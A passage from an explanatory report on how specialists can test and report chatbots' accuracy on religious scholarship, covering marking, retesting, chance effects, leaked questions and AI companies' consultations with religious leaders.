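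Marking may also become more expensive. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models. For example, a second-year student might notice when a chatbot confuses two centuries, but not when it confuses two recensions of a Latin sermon.

### Report the results and test again

Chowdhury and colleagues advise organisers to recheck every flagged answer and remove any that testers flagged wrongly. They also warn against judging a whole system by one bad result. A useful report states how the testers chose the questions, which model and settings they used, who marked the answers and how often the markers disagreed. It should include some full answers so other specialists can challenge the marks.

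The organisers should send the findings to the model's developer and check after six months or a year whether anything has changed. Repeating only the questions that the model got wrong would be misleading, because a later version can fail questions that an earlier one answered well. In the medical test, GPT-3.5 answered 279 prompts well and 97 badly, but at least one later version gave a bad answer to 81 of the 279. Testers who reran only the 97 failures would have missed all 81. The abstract describes these 81 as 21.5% of GPT-3.5's appropriate answers, but they are 29% of those answers and 21.5% of all the prompts.

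Chang and colleagues compared one answer from each version, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Chance can also make a model seem to improve. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting any question wrong. It will fail about 30 of 300 questions. If the testers repeat only those 30, it will fail about 3, even though the model hasn't changed.

New questions avoid both problems and also guard against leaks. Gao and colleagues and Kadous and colleagues have published their questions online, so later models may have trained on them. The library could publish a few examples, keep the rest private, and have specialists write new questions on the same plan for the next round. A model that has learned to tell the two Ibn Rushds apart may still confuse Ibn Hajar al-Asqalani, the fifteenth-century hadith scholar, with Ibn Hajar al-Haytami, a jurist of the following century.

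### Consultations about values are a different exercise

AI companies also invited religious leaders to meetings in 2026, but mostly to discuss how models should behave. According to Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion* (October 2026), Anthropic said in May that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company said it wanted to learn how good character forms and did not aim to align its models with any one tradition.

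Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, attended one of these meetings with Christians from several denominations. Anthropic's staff explained how their models work, and the guests then responded. The discussion ranged from whether humans have souls to whether young schoolchildren should use chatbots, and Sullivan was impressed by how seriously the company took it. But Business Standard doesn't describe anyone marking a chatbot's answers, and a company could learn a lot from such a meeting without correcting its chatbot's errors, such as misquoting the Talmud.

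Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, worries that AI mixes traditions together until they lose what makes them distinct. A red-team could test whether this is happening to religious doctrine. Specialists would ask a chatbot how several traditions understand forgiveness, remove the names and any giveaway terms from the answers, and see whether colleagues could still tell which tradition each answer described.
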